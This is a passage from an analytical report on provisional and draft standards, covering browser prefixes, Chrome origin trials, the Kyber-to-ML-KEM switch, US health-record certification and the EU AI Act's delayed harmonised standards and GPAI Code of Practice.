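Prefixes meet the test for lock-in. Designers knew other names existed and could add them to a page in a few lines. But the owner of a finished site that worked on iPhones gained very little from paying someone to edit it, and leaving it alone mostly hurt people who used other browsers.

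Browser makers tried incompatible ways of describing color gradients, and the working group learned from these experiments and eventually settled on a single syntax. Meyer considered this a major success for prefixes. However, pages written in WebKit's original syntax remained online, and Sivonen suggested writing a specification for that syntax so that other browsers could display them.

### Protocol names that began with "X-"

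Internet engineers had a similar convention for email headers, file types and other labels that programs exchange. They put "X-" in front of a name to show that it was not standard. If the label became popular and the IETF standardized it, the standard version normally dropped the "X-". Existing programs still sent the old name, so new ones had to understand both. Çelik gave the example of PNG images, for which browsers have to accept both image/png and image/x-png.

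In June 2012, the IETF published *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham, 2012) as a Best Current Practice, RFC 6648. Saint-Andre and colleagues advised against using the "X-" prefix for new names because in practice the convention "causes more problems than it solves". They recommended choosing a meaningful name that nobody else appeared to be using. They also recommended that protocol designers set up public registries of names, with simple procedures and, where appropriate, a provisional section.

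A registry can mark a name as provisional without putting that status in the name itself. When the name becomes standard, the registry's managers change one entry, and nobody has to update any software.

This works well if the design stays the same. If the final version is incompatible with the early one, the two still need different names, or a program cannot determine which version it has received. The "X-" cases that led to duplicate names are also fairly mild examples of lock-in. The duplicates add some extra code and confusion, but a browser shows the same picture whichever name a server uses.

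### Chrome's origin trials

When Google split its browser engine from WebKit in 2013, it decided not to add new prefixed features. Google's *Origin Trials* draft specification attributes the earlier lock-in partly to experimental features being too widely available. In Igalia's 2026 interview *Eric and Brian talk to Google's Johnny Stenback and Rick Byers*, Byers, a leader of the Chrome team, said the alternative to prefixes came from a 2014 discussion led by Jacob Rossi of Microsoft.

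In an origin trial, a developer registers a website and accepts that the feature is experimental and temporary. The developer then receives a token, a piece of signed text that works only for that site and feature. When Chrome finds the token on a page, it turns the feature on for the visitor. Byers thought the explicit agreement had proved more valuable than the team expected, because developers who accept it are more likely to write pages that also work without the feature.

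Trials can run for up to six Chrome releases, or about 24 weeks, according to *Running an Origin Trial* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. To extend one, the feature's developers must show substantial progress towards release and get approval from at least one of the "API owners", the engineers who decide which features Chrome adopts.

Chrome also automatically disables a trial feature on every site if pages using it exceed 0.5 percent of all Chrome page loads, according to Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*. A site that accounts for 2 percent of Chrome page loads could therefore use the feature on at most a quarter of its own page loads without exceeding this limit, even if no other site joined the trial.

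#### Why the cap is automatic

The original cap was much lower, at 0.03 percent. Komoroske (2017), in *Changing the "fuse" threshold to allow short-term experimentation even by large sites?*, pointed out that this excluded large sites from trials, even of features meant mainly for them. A colleague proposed 0.5 percent, averaged over 14 days. This would be enough for statistically useful results, but too little to make other browser makers feel they had to copy an unproven design, as they had with -webkit-.

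Komoroske wanted more testing by large sites but insisted on a specific, automatic threshold. He compared the situation to a game of chicken, in which a player gains by visibly giving up the ability to swerve. If engineers had to decide each time whether to break a popular site, its owner could press them not to, whereas an automatic threshold would break the site unless someone intervened.

Ben Maurer of Facebook objected that total use is a poor measure of how much sites depend on a feature. If Facebook turned on a feature for 90 percent of its users, it would still have to maintain a version of the site that worked without it for the other 10 percent. If 90 sites, each a hundredth of Facebook's size, turned it on for everyone, total use would be the same, but those sites might never test their pages without it. Maurer suggested requiring large sites to leave the feature off for some users.

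Ian Clelland, another Chrome engineer, replied that the team had considered but rejected switching trials off at random, because small demonstration sites need a feature to work for every visitor. He also thought 0.5 percent was high, since it meant Chrome might break one page load in 200. Komoroske doubted that voluntary promises from large companies would be enough, because the people who made them were often overruled by colleagues.

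#### Extensions and exceptions

Chrome's engineers have sometimes relaxed both limits. The Trust Token trial tested whether websites could use anonymous tokens to detect fraud without tracking people. It began with Chrome 84 in 2020 and was due to end with Chrome 87, according to *Intent to Extend Origin Trial* (Valdez, 2020). Later requests moved the end to Chrome 91, then 94, and finally 101, in April 2022.

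In September 2020 the API owners also agreed to raise the cap to 5 percent, because companies testing the tokens needed more data to train their fraud-detection models. *Trust Token API / fallback nonstandard origin trial plan* (Van Cleve, 2020) records the discussion. The following March, the Trust Token team asked to make the feature available in 95 percent of browsers. At the time, it was available in 10 to 15 percent of browsers and used on about 2 percent of page loads. If use had grown in proportion, the feature would have reached 13 to 19 percent of page loads, at least 25 times the standard cap.

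One reviewer, Yoav Weiss, said this was "not-really-distinguishable from actually shipping it". The API owners eventually approved a limit of 20 percent, on condition that the team make incompatible changes within two releases. In their new policy for such cases, they called the higher limit "an acknowledged risk".

The incompatible changes allowed many more people to use the feature than the cap did. They still protected against lock-in, because old code would soon stop working and site owners had to keep updating it. This approach probably suits a trial with a few well-funded participants better than one with thousands of small sites.

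Another trial, of features for online advertising, ran from Chrome 101 to Chrome 115, also well beyond the usual six releases.

Chrome's engineers also use the system to let sites temporarily keep a feature that Chrome is removing or restricting. These "deprecation trials" have no cap. One concerns SharedArrayBuffer, which lets different parts of a web application share memory. For security reasons, Chrome now limits it to pages isolated from other sites' content, but registered sites have been able to use it without that isolation since Chrome 92, released in 2021.

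In May 2025, the team described an extension to Chrome 142 as the last (Chromestatus, 2025, *Intent to Extend Experiment*). That October it asked for a sixth extension, to Chrome 146, because Google Earth had not finished moving to the new system. It also admitted that it had not closed the trial to new sites, a step it had discussed a year earlier. In April 2026, another company wrote in the same discussion that about a fifth of its clients still needed the old behavior.

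SharedArrayBuffer, though not an early draft, had established users before anyone tried to limit it. Chrome could have turned off the old behavior with an update at any time. The sites using it knew of a safer arrangement but had not finished moving to it, so the case passes the lock-in test, at least for now.

#### Has the scheme worked?

Byers estimated that Chrome had run about 450 origin trials. Neither he nor Stenback knew of one that had forced Chrome to keep a design it wanted to change. This is encouraging, but both help run the program, and nobody had compiled the results.

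Such a count could also miss features released with flaws their authors chose not to fix. Chase (2016), in *Origin Trials*, reported complaints that developers saw trials as a shortcut to release, and that some feature authors avoided improvements that would inconvenience participants. A feature left flawed for this reason would move smoothly from trial to release and look like a success. Chase proposed turning every feature off for at least a week before release, so that authors would feel freer to change it and sites would have to cope without it.

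Other companies can also release a feature while Chrome is still testing it. Samsung turned on WebVR, an early system for virtual reality on the web, by default in its browser. Chrome's developers later released a redesigned system under a different name, WebXR, which prevented a conflict with pages written for Samsung's version.

The scheme has a mixed record of learning from trials. Chrome once required participants to give feedback, but Stenback said the forms rarely produced anything very useful, and feedback has been optional since February 2024. Many companies prefer to comment privately, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what a trial found. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) proposed releasing the Prompt API, which gives websites access to a language model in the browser. The decision drew considerable criticism, and Byers later said he had been wrong to accept a vague statement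 about partners' support.

If nobody tries a feature during its trial, Byers takes this, even without comments, as a sign that the feature is not ready for release.

### Temporary numbers in encryption

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, begins with the two computers comparing the versions they support. While the IETF was developing TLS 1.3, each draft could have its own version number. Draft 18 used 0x7f12, for example, where 12 is hexadecimal for 18. The final version, published in August 2018, used 0x0304. If a browser supported only draft 18 of TLS 1.3 and a server only draft 23, they could recognize the mismatch and use TLS 1.2 instead.

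Engineers later used a similar method to replace an early form of post-quantum encryption. When two computers connect, they agree on a secret key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out that key from messages recorded years earlier, so browser makers wanted protection before the new standard was ready. Chrome combined a draft algorithm called Kyber with an established one, X25519. If Kyber had turned out to be weak, X25519 would still have protected the connection against ordinary computers.

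The US standards agency NIST made small technical changes to Kyber and renamed it ML-KEM. The two versions were incompatible, so the final one received a new identifier.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Chrome 124 turns on draft Kyber by default on desktop computers |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the final ML-KEM standard |
| September 2024 | Google announces the replacement |
| October 2024 | Firefox 132 replaces draft Kyber with ML-KEM |
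| November 2024 | Chrome 131 does the same |
| August 2026 | The IETF publishes the ML-KEM identifiers for TLS and declares the draft ones obsolete |

Chromium's *Intent to Ship* describes the plan to turn on Kyber, and Google's *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024) explains how Chrome would remove it. The identifier changed from 0x6399 for the draft version to 0x11EC for the final one. A server that recognized only the old number could still connect using X25519, but without protection against quantum computers. If both versions had shared a number, the browser and server would have tried to use incompatible methods and the connection would have failed.

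Google decided not to support both versions in Chrome, partly because it feared that servers would keep using the draft and partly because of message size. Chrome sends its part of the key exchange in its opening message, before it knows which method the server prefers. That part takes 32 bytes for X25519 alone and 1,216 for the combined method, so offering both versions would have taken about 2,400 bytes. Servers could support both more easily, and Google gave their operators until Chrome 131 to prepare. Mozilla's change request, jschanck's *Replace xyber768d00 with mlkem768x25519*, cited signs that server support would be widespread by mid-October.

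The browser makers therefore retired the draft almost two years before the IETF declared it obsolete. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) added a note to the public registry that the draft identifiers were obsolete, and the registry now lists them as discouraged.

The new method's name, X25519MLKEM768, is still slightly misleading because the ML-KEM data comes first. BoringSSL's *Implement X25519MLKEM768 for TLS*, a change to Google's encryption library, notes that the draft had used the opposite order. The new order helps users comply with US government rules on approved encryption. The name breaks the IETF's usual convention, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute only to "historical reasons". By the time they published, browsers had used the name for nearly two years, but it does little harm.

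### Wi-Fi products built to a draft

The Wi-Fi standard 802.11n had a much larger installed base, which was harder to replace. In June 2007, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that tests products, began certifying equipment against the second draft. By the time IEEE approved the final standard in September 2009, many people had bought certified routers and laptops, which continued to work with new equipment.

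Wi-Fi products built to the draft remained compatible mainly because the committee kept the core of the draft. The Wi-Fi Alliance added tests for optional features in 2009 but did not require manufacturers to retest products it had already certified. Wi-Fi devices also signal which features they support, so a new router could use an extra feature with a new laptop and leave it off with an older one.

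Certifying products against a late draft was also important. Some manufacturers had sold equipment based on earlier proposals, and products from different companies often worked poorly together. By the second draft, the committee had settled more of the design, and the Alliance's tests gave manufacturers a common version to build.

Members had good reason to reject an incompatible improvement because so many products were already in use. But draft 802.11n does not pass the lock-in test without evidence that they rejected a better proposal for this reason.

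### What made early versions removable?

The cases differ in how people identified the early version, what depended on it and whether an update could remove it.

| Case | How people identified the early version | What depended on it | Could updates remove it? | Lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -webkit- features | Prefix | Web pages | Updates reached browsers but not pages | Yes |
| "X-" names | Prefix | Programs and stored files | Only in part | Mostly of names |
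| Origin trials | Token on each site | A limited share of page loads | Yes, from Google | None known |
| SharedArrayBuffer | Token on each site | Established web applications | Yes, but Google delayed | Yes, for some sites |
| Draft Kyber | Temporary number | Browsers and servers | Yes | No |
| Draft 802.11n | Certification label | Equipment in homes and offices | Software only, not radio hardware | Not shown |

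A separate name lets people tell versions apart, but it does not keep them from depending on the early one. Çelik said that Mozilla had successfully removed -moz- names after releasing the standard versions, while other companies had to adopt -webkit- names. Both used the same kind of prefix, and the main difference was that far more mobile sites relied only on WebKit's version.

Çelik also thought a shared prefix such as -beta- would be harder to remove than a single company's prefix, because designers would expect a shared one to work everywhere. The long life of "X-" names supports this.

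Remote updates help most when they reach everything that contains the draft. Browser makers could replace Kyber because its identifier was in browsers and server software, which engineers maintain, and website designers never had to type it. An update could also have removed -webkit- names from browsers, but the names would have remained in millions of pages that their authors no longer maintained.

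An automatic shut-off works mainly by keeping the installed base small. It also shifts the burden of getting agreement to those who want to keep the feature, who must persuade the API owners to make an exception. The owners made one for Trust Token, but required three approvals instead of the usual one.

Standards committees rarely have a comparable switch. Even after an ISO PAS expires, products built to it keep working, and contracts can still refer to it. For physical products, the closest equivalent may be a certificate with an end date. If laboratories certified home batteries against a provisional fire test for only three years, manufacturers would then have to retest any models they still sold. The laboratories could use the latest version of the test, but batteries already in people's homes would stay there.

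## What happens when a law depends on an unfinished standard?

A law that requires companies to use an unfinished standard gives them a common rule early, but it also requires them to follow the standard's mistakes. If lawmakers wait for a finished standard instead, companies may face a law that nobody is sure how to follow. US regulators required an unfinished standard for health records in 2012. The European Union chose to wait for finished standards for its AI Act, and in July 2026 it postponed the Act's main requirements, partly because the standards were not ready.

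### A trial text in American health records

In 2011 the US government began paying doctors and hospitals to use certified electronic health records. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, sets the certification requirements. Its first rules accepted two formats for sending a summary of a patient's care, so every product had to handle both.

In September 2012 ONC chose a single format, HL7's Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA). HL7 had published the required version, Release 1.1, two months earlier as a draft for trial use.

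A C-CDA document records information such as medicines, allergies and test results in two forms, as ordinary text for doctors to read and as coded entries for computers to process. It builds on CDA, an older HL7 standard. According to *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a review of HL7's formats, CDA was one of the most widely adopted parts of its generation of standards. One reason was that clinicians could read a document even when their software could not process all the coded data.

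In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore and colleagues (2014) examined how well products produced the coded part. They contacted 107 health technology organizations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 technologies. They ran the samples through an automated scoring tool and a validator used in certification, inspected them by hand, and then discussed the results with the vendors.

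They recorded 615 errors and variations in how products expressed the data, about 29 per product. From these they identified 11 areas that would hinder the exchange of usable data. The vendors volunteered, and those with the worst products probably had less reason to take part, so products in the wider market may have been worse.

D'Amore and colleagues counted both errors and variations that the trial text allowed, so not all of the 615 observations point to flaws in the text. If the specification requires the dose of a medicine and a product leaves it out, the vendor has made an error. If the dose is optional, one product may include it and another may not, and both comply. Better testing might fix the first problem, but only a change to the text can fix the second.

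ONC's next certification rule, in October 2015, added a test of how completely and accurately products create C-CDA documents and required a newer version of the format, Release 2.1, which was still a trial-use standard. ONC had first proposed Release 2.0, but HL7 then produced 2.1 so that systems built for Release 1.1 could still read the new documents. These changes fit the study's findings, but the study may not have prompted them.

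Doctors and hospitals in the federal payment programs did not have to use products certified under the 2015 rule until 2019. The programs therefore still accepted products built to the July 2012 draft until the end of 2018, more than four years after D'Amore and colleagues published their results.

Still, the mandate produced much of the evidence about what was wrong. Without it, fewer vendors would have built the format by 2014, and the researchers would have had fewer documents to compare.

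### Waiting for a better version of FHIR

ONC was more patient with HL7's next major standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR lets a program request a single piece of information over the web, such as a patient's list of medicines, instead of a whole document. HL7 published three trial versions between 2014 and 2017.

The 2015 certification rule required products to offer an interface through which other programs could request data, but it did not specify a standard, so vendors could try FHIR or something else. As a result, an app developer might have to write a separate connection for each vendor's product.

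In early 2019 ONC proposed to require FHIR Release 2, the trial version from 2015, which several large vendors had already built into their products. At the end of December 2018, HL7 had published Release 4, the first release with normative content, meaning parts that HL7 had committed to keeping stable. ONC asked the public whether it should require Release 2 alone, allow a newer version alongside it, or go straight to Release 4. Its final rule, published in May 2020, required Release 4 alone. Vendors eventually had until the end of 2022 to supply it to their customers.

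| HL7 text | Published | Status | Role in US certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CDA Release 1.1 | July 2012 | Trial use | Required by the 2012 rule |
| C-CDA Release 2.1 | August 2015 | Trial use | Required by the 2015 rule |
| FHIR Release 2 | 2015 | Trial use | Proposed in 2019, then dropped |
| FHIR Release 3 | 2017 | Trial use | Considered as an option |
| FHIR Release 4 | December 2018 | Partly normative | Required by the 2020 rule |

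The change of version probably saved the industry money. Release 2 and Release 4 are not fully compatible, so vendors that had not yet adopted FHIR would have built Release 2 to get certified and then rebuilt their products for Release 4. Vendors that already had Release 2 needed to upgrade anyway, and ONC gave them more than two years to do it.

Even so, ONC adopted Release 4 before the standard was finished. Much of it, including the part for prescribing medicines, was still in trial use. So was the guide ONC adopted with it, which specifies how American systems should use FHIR. The law now depended on a text with stable foundations but details that could still change.

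The results have been fairly encouraging. *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care* notes that by 2024 certified systems had to support SMART on FHIR, a framework for connecting outside apps to health records. It also cites a 2023 project that brought patients' own reports of their health into records at 18 outpatient sites using three different record systems. ONC wanted to make this kind of connection routine, though one project does not show that data moves freely everywhere.

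### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Their systems must also achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the Act leaves largely to technical standards to define.

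The standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites them, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, as with other harmonised standards. A provider may comply in another way, but then it has to show the authorities that it does.

A Technical Specification cannot give providers a presumption of conformity, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as a European Standard that the Commission has requested. ONC could require a text that HL7 had labeled as a trial, but the Commission had no equivalent document to cite while JTC 21 was working on the full standards.

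#### How the deadlines slipped

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed the August deadline that the Commission set in June 2025. The new date was hardly realistic, since CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would continue into 2026.

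The subject was difficult, and many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.

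Two weeks later the boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would receive the results "for information and final comments". If a draft then passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual final vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The measures were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

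#### The drafters' objections

Specialists working on the standards strongly opposed the plan, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*. Leaders of several of the projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that handing drafts to chosen experts broke the organizations' own rules and the core principles of standardization. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS. People may disagree about values as well as technical facts on these subjects.

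The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the decision was testing global confidence in European standards, since governments and companies accept standards in large part because they are based on consensus.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to every national member and stakeholder. ETUC reported that the chair of JTC 21 also worked with project leaders on an implementation plan that took their concerns into account.

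The enquiry vote is a real safeguard, since national bodies can still reject a bad draft. But drafters can normally use the comments to correct a draft before anyone has to rely on it. Under the October measures, a standard could acquire legal force before its drafters had considered the problems raised in the comments. This is close to trial use in substance, but HL7 labels its trial texts, whereas a provider would see the same label on one of the new European Standards as on any other.

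#### What exists so far

By 21 October 2026, the Commission had cited one standard for high-risk systems, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. The table shows how far the main drafts had progressed since the technical boards intervened.

| Subject | November 2025 | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In public enquiry | Cited in October 2026 |
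| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Draft about to go to ballot | Final draft in June 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Drafting under a new scope | In public enquiry by June 2026 |
| Risk management | Working group resolving objections | In development |
| Dataset quality; bias | Working drafts expected in December | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for preview | In development |

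Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) gives the June stages. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard as the first to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost three and a half years after the original request.

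This standard is a weak argument for the new procedure, or at least for its drafting group, because the standard's working group had agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting where they adopted the measures. The standard also covers only part of what a provider needs. A company that follows it can show that it has proper procedures and records, but not that its hiring software is accurate or its training data suitable.

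Public scrutiny of the process has also increased. In summer 2025, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that AI standards are adopted transparently and inclusively. On 27 November 2026, her office announced that she had asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

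### Postponing the law

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The reasons given include delays in finishing the standards and appointing national authorities.

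The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Until then, companies had to plan for the possibility that the original rules would apply in August.

The Commission had first proposed that the rules apply 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the December 2027 and August 2028 dates as final limits. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan for. Fixed dates also give companies that help write the standards less to gain from delay, because slow drafting does not automatically postpone the law.

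The disadvantage is that the standards may be late again. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several were expected only by April 2027. If the Commission took three months to cite them, as it did with the quality management standard, companies would have about five months to apply them before December.

#### Who loses while the standards are missing?

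Without a standard, providers have to decide for themselves what a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means, and a regulator may later disagree. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to justify their interpretation in detail, which is harder for small companies.

Some manufacturers may also lose a cheaper way of getting approval. Under certain product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor. If the product is a high-risk AI system, the amended Act allows this only when the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the technical requirements for such systems. With only a quality management standard available, no manufacturer could meet that condition.

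The delay also disadvantages people affected by AI systems. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in early 2027 will not have the protection that the law would have provided under its original timetable.

The delay could also exempt more systems from the rules. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption extends to new units of the same model. A company could therefore start selling a system in November 2027 and continue indefinitely without complying, provided that it left the design largely unchanged. This gives the company a reason to avoid major improvements, because they would bring the system under the rules.

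### The Commission's fallbacks

The AI Act includes a substitute for missing standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if it has asked for a standard and the standards organizations have refused, missed the deadline or produced an inadequate one. It must also find that no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. Providers that follow a common specification get the same presumption of compliance. Those that don't must justify their own solution as at least equivalent.

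A common specification works rather like a provisional standard. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the common specification. However, the specification has no expiry date, so it stays in force if no such standard is cited.

The deadline condition was met in August 2025. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* urged the Commission to use the power and to write the specifications through a more open and participatory process. They argue that decisions about rights should not depend on committees in which industry has a strong position. But the Commission would need much of the same technical expertise and would face the same disagreements over bias and data. Using the power might also discourage JTC 21's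 volunteers, who could reasonably wonder whether anyone would use their drafts.

The Commission instead planned non-binding guidelines as an interim measure, according to documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv and summarized by CADE. These would explain what the Commission expects if the standards are still missing, and reduce the pressure for another postponement. Guidelines are quicker to write and revise than a common specification, but providers who follow them get no presumption of compliance, and a court could interpret the law differently.

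### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. From the beginning, the Act has let providers of these models rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is published.

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Its signatories promise, among other things, to write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks and to review it at least once a year.

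#### What does a company gain by signing?

Signing the Code is voluntary and brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. A signatory can point to the Code to show how it meets its obligations, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must demonstrate another adequate way of complying and may receive more requests for information.

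The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 amendment that a code of practice does not create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still decide that a signatory has broken the law.

Unlike most standards, the Code was ready before the rules took effect, though only by about three weeks. It was also available to companies that had no part in writing it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign, so the Code did not become a universal rule.

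#### How can the Code change?

The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code where appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission and a board of national representatives to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its aims, and the Commission must publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. The Act sets no expiry date for the Code and no schedule for new editions.

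The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. This should make a revised Code easier to bring into use, because the Commission does not have to amend a legal act each time.

Some changes do not require a revision of the Code. Each company can update its own framework as testing methods improve, and the Commission can help clarify what a commitment means. In October 2026 the Commission published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who is responsible for risk inside a company. The report concentrates on the duty it considers most in need of clarification, the duty to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It offers a checklist based on legal analysis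 and practice in other safety-critical industries.

Such a report can settle doubts quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether the four roles reduce risk. To find out, somebody would need to compare how companies applied the roles and what happened afterwards.

#### A bridge with no far end

According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and instead presented the Code as a comparable practical tool. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as the quality management standard did, the first citation would come in about June 2030.

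The Commission also cannot adopt common specifications for these models, because Article 41 allows them only after it has requested a standard, and it has not done so. The Code, a temporary arrangement, is therefore the only one in place for now.

| Document | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | What happens when a harmonised standard arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of compliance | Not applicable |
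| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of compliance | The Commission repeals the overlapping parts |
| Fallback guidelines | The Commission | An indication of what the Commission expects | They are meant to be temporary |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office's support | A recognized way to demonstrate compliance | Companies are expected to move to the standard |

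### Which risk is worse?

The American and European cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. C-CDA is a data format, and if the coded entries are wrong, a doctor can often still read the text beside them. The European standards are supposed to describe when an AI system is safe and fair enough to sell. A mistake in them could let a harmful product be sold with a legal presumption in its favor, so the argument for citing an early draft is weaker in Europe.

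A draft is also harder to replace when a law requires it than when customers do. The carmakers that required ISO/TS 16949 could replace it once they agreed on a successor, but a regulator has to propose a new rule, take comments and give people time to adapt. In the meantime, a company that improves on the old version may get no credit for it.

Waiting for the finished standards carried its own risk. The EU set its deadline for high-risk systems before the standards existed and provided no agreed temporary text for providers. When the standards were late, its main choices were to enforce unclear requirements or postpone them. The EU handled general-purpose models better in this respect, because the Code gave companies something definite to follow from the start.

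Of these cases, ONC probably timed its FHIR requirements best. It first required vendors to provide access to data through an interface and let them experiment with how to do it. It chose a version of FHIR about five years later, when several vendors had experience and the most important parts were stable. This approach suits requirements that a regulator can check without a detailed standard, such as whether an outside program can obtain a patient's data. It is much harder to check whether an AI system's training data is "appropriate".

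### Can a law keep up with its standard?

A law can refer to a standard with or without a date. With an undated reference, each new edition automatically becomes part of the law. This keeps the law current, but it lets a private committee change people's legal obligations without a public decision, and companies cannot know in advance what they will have to do.

US federal agencies incorporate one particular edition of a document into a regulation, so later editions have no effect until the agency amends the rule. The European Commission also cites particular editions. Dated references give companies certainty, but they are also the main reason an old draft can remain in law after a newer edition has replaced it.

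CEN and CENELEC have promised to address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standards they are rushing to finish. Even after that version is published, the earlier one, with its known problems, will carry the legal presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the new one.

#### Transition periods

Regulators usually accept the old and new editions together for a time, so that companies can adapt. For example, in a rule published in January 2024, ONC adopted a newer version of the American guide to FHIR and set its adoption of the earlier version to expire on 1 January 2026. Vendors could use either version for about two years.

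A long transition period can keep a faulty standard in use well after it has been corrected. Suppose a law cites the battery committee's fire test in 2027, and investigators show in 2029 that some packs pass it and later catch fire. The committee takes a year to correct the test, the regulator takes another year to cite the new edition, and manufacturers get two years to adapt. They can legally use the faulty test until 2033, four years after the discovery. Cutting the transition to six months would save a year and a half, which may be worthwhile for a dangerous fault but needlessly expensive for a minor one.

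A transition period should also apply to products still on sale. If the law exempts every existing design, as the AI Act largely does, companies can keep selling products that follow the old practice after the transition ends.

#### Permission to use newer versions

ONC's 2020 rule introduced another remedy, the Standards Version Advancement Process. After HL7 or another organization publishes a new version of a standard, ONC asks for public comments, and the head of ONC can then approve the version for voluntary use. Vendors can then update their certified products without waiting for a new regulation. In the battery example, manufacturers could switch to the corrected test as soon as the regulator approved it, perhaps in 2030, but they would not have to before 2033.

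Making a new version optional helps companies that want to improve, and the regulator can learn from their experience before making it compulsory. Companies that prefer the old version can keep using it, however. Several versions may then be in use together, which is a serious problem for products that exchange data. HL7 reduced that problem by making C-CDA Release 2.1 documents readable by older systems.

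For a safety standard, the regulator should check that the new version is at least as strict as the old one, even though the products may not need to work together. Otherwise, a committee under pressure from manufacturers could weaken the test, and companies could adopt the weaker version before anyone had reviewed the law.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, so a European provider could already use a corrected edition before the Commission cites it and argue that its system meets the Act's requirements. But the provider would lose the presumption of compliance for the parts it had changed, while a competitor using the older text would keep it.

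## Do public agencies revise interim guidance as evidence arrives?

Some do, but usually only when someone has arranged a review in advance. A public agency can issue interim guidance on its own authority and change it without a committee vote. The European Commission plans to issue such guidance where AI standards are missing, and the US agency NIST does so with its AI drafts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, issued 84 new guidance documents in three years, according to its *Draft Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance*. To save time, the FDA invited comments after publication instead of before.

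The same freedom allows an agency to leave its guidance unrevised. An ISO committee has to convert or withdraw a PAS within six years, but agencies often have no rule requiring them to review their guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rewrote its guidelines on genetic engineering five times in six years, while the FDA left some drafts unchanged for more than twenty years.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

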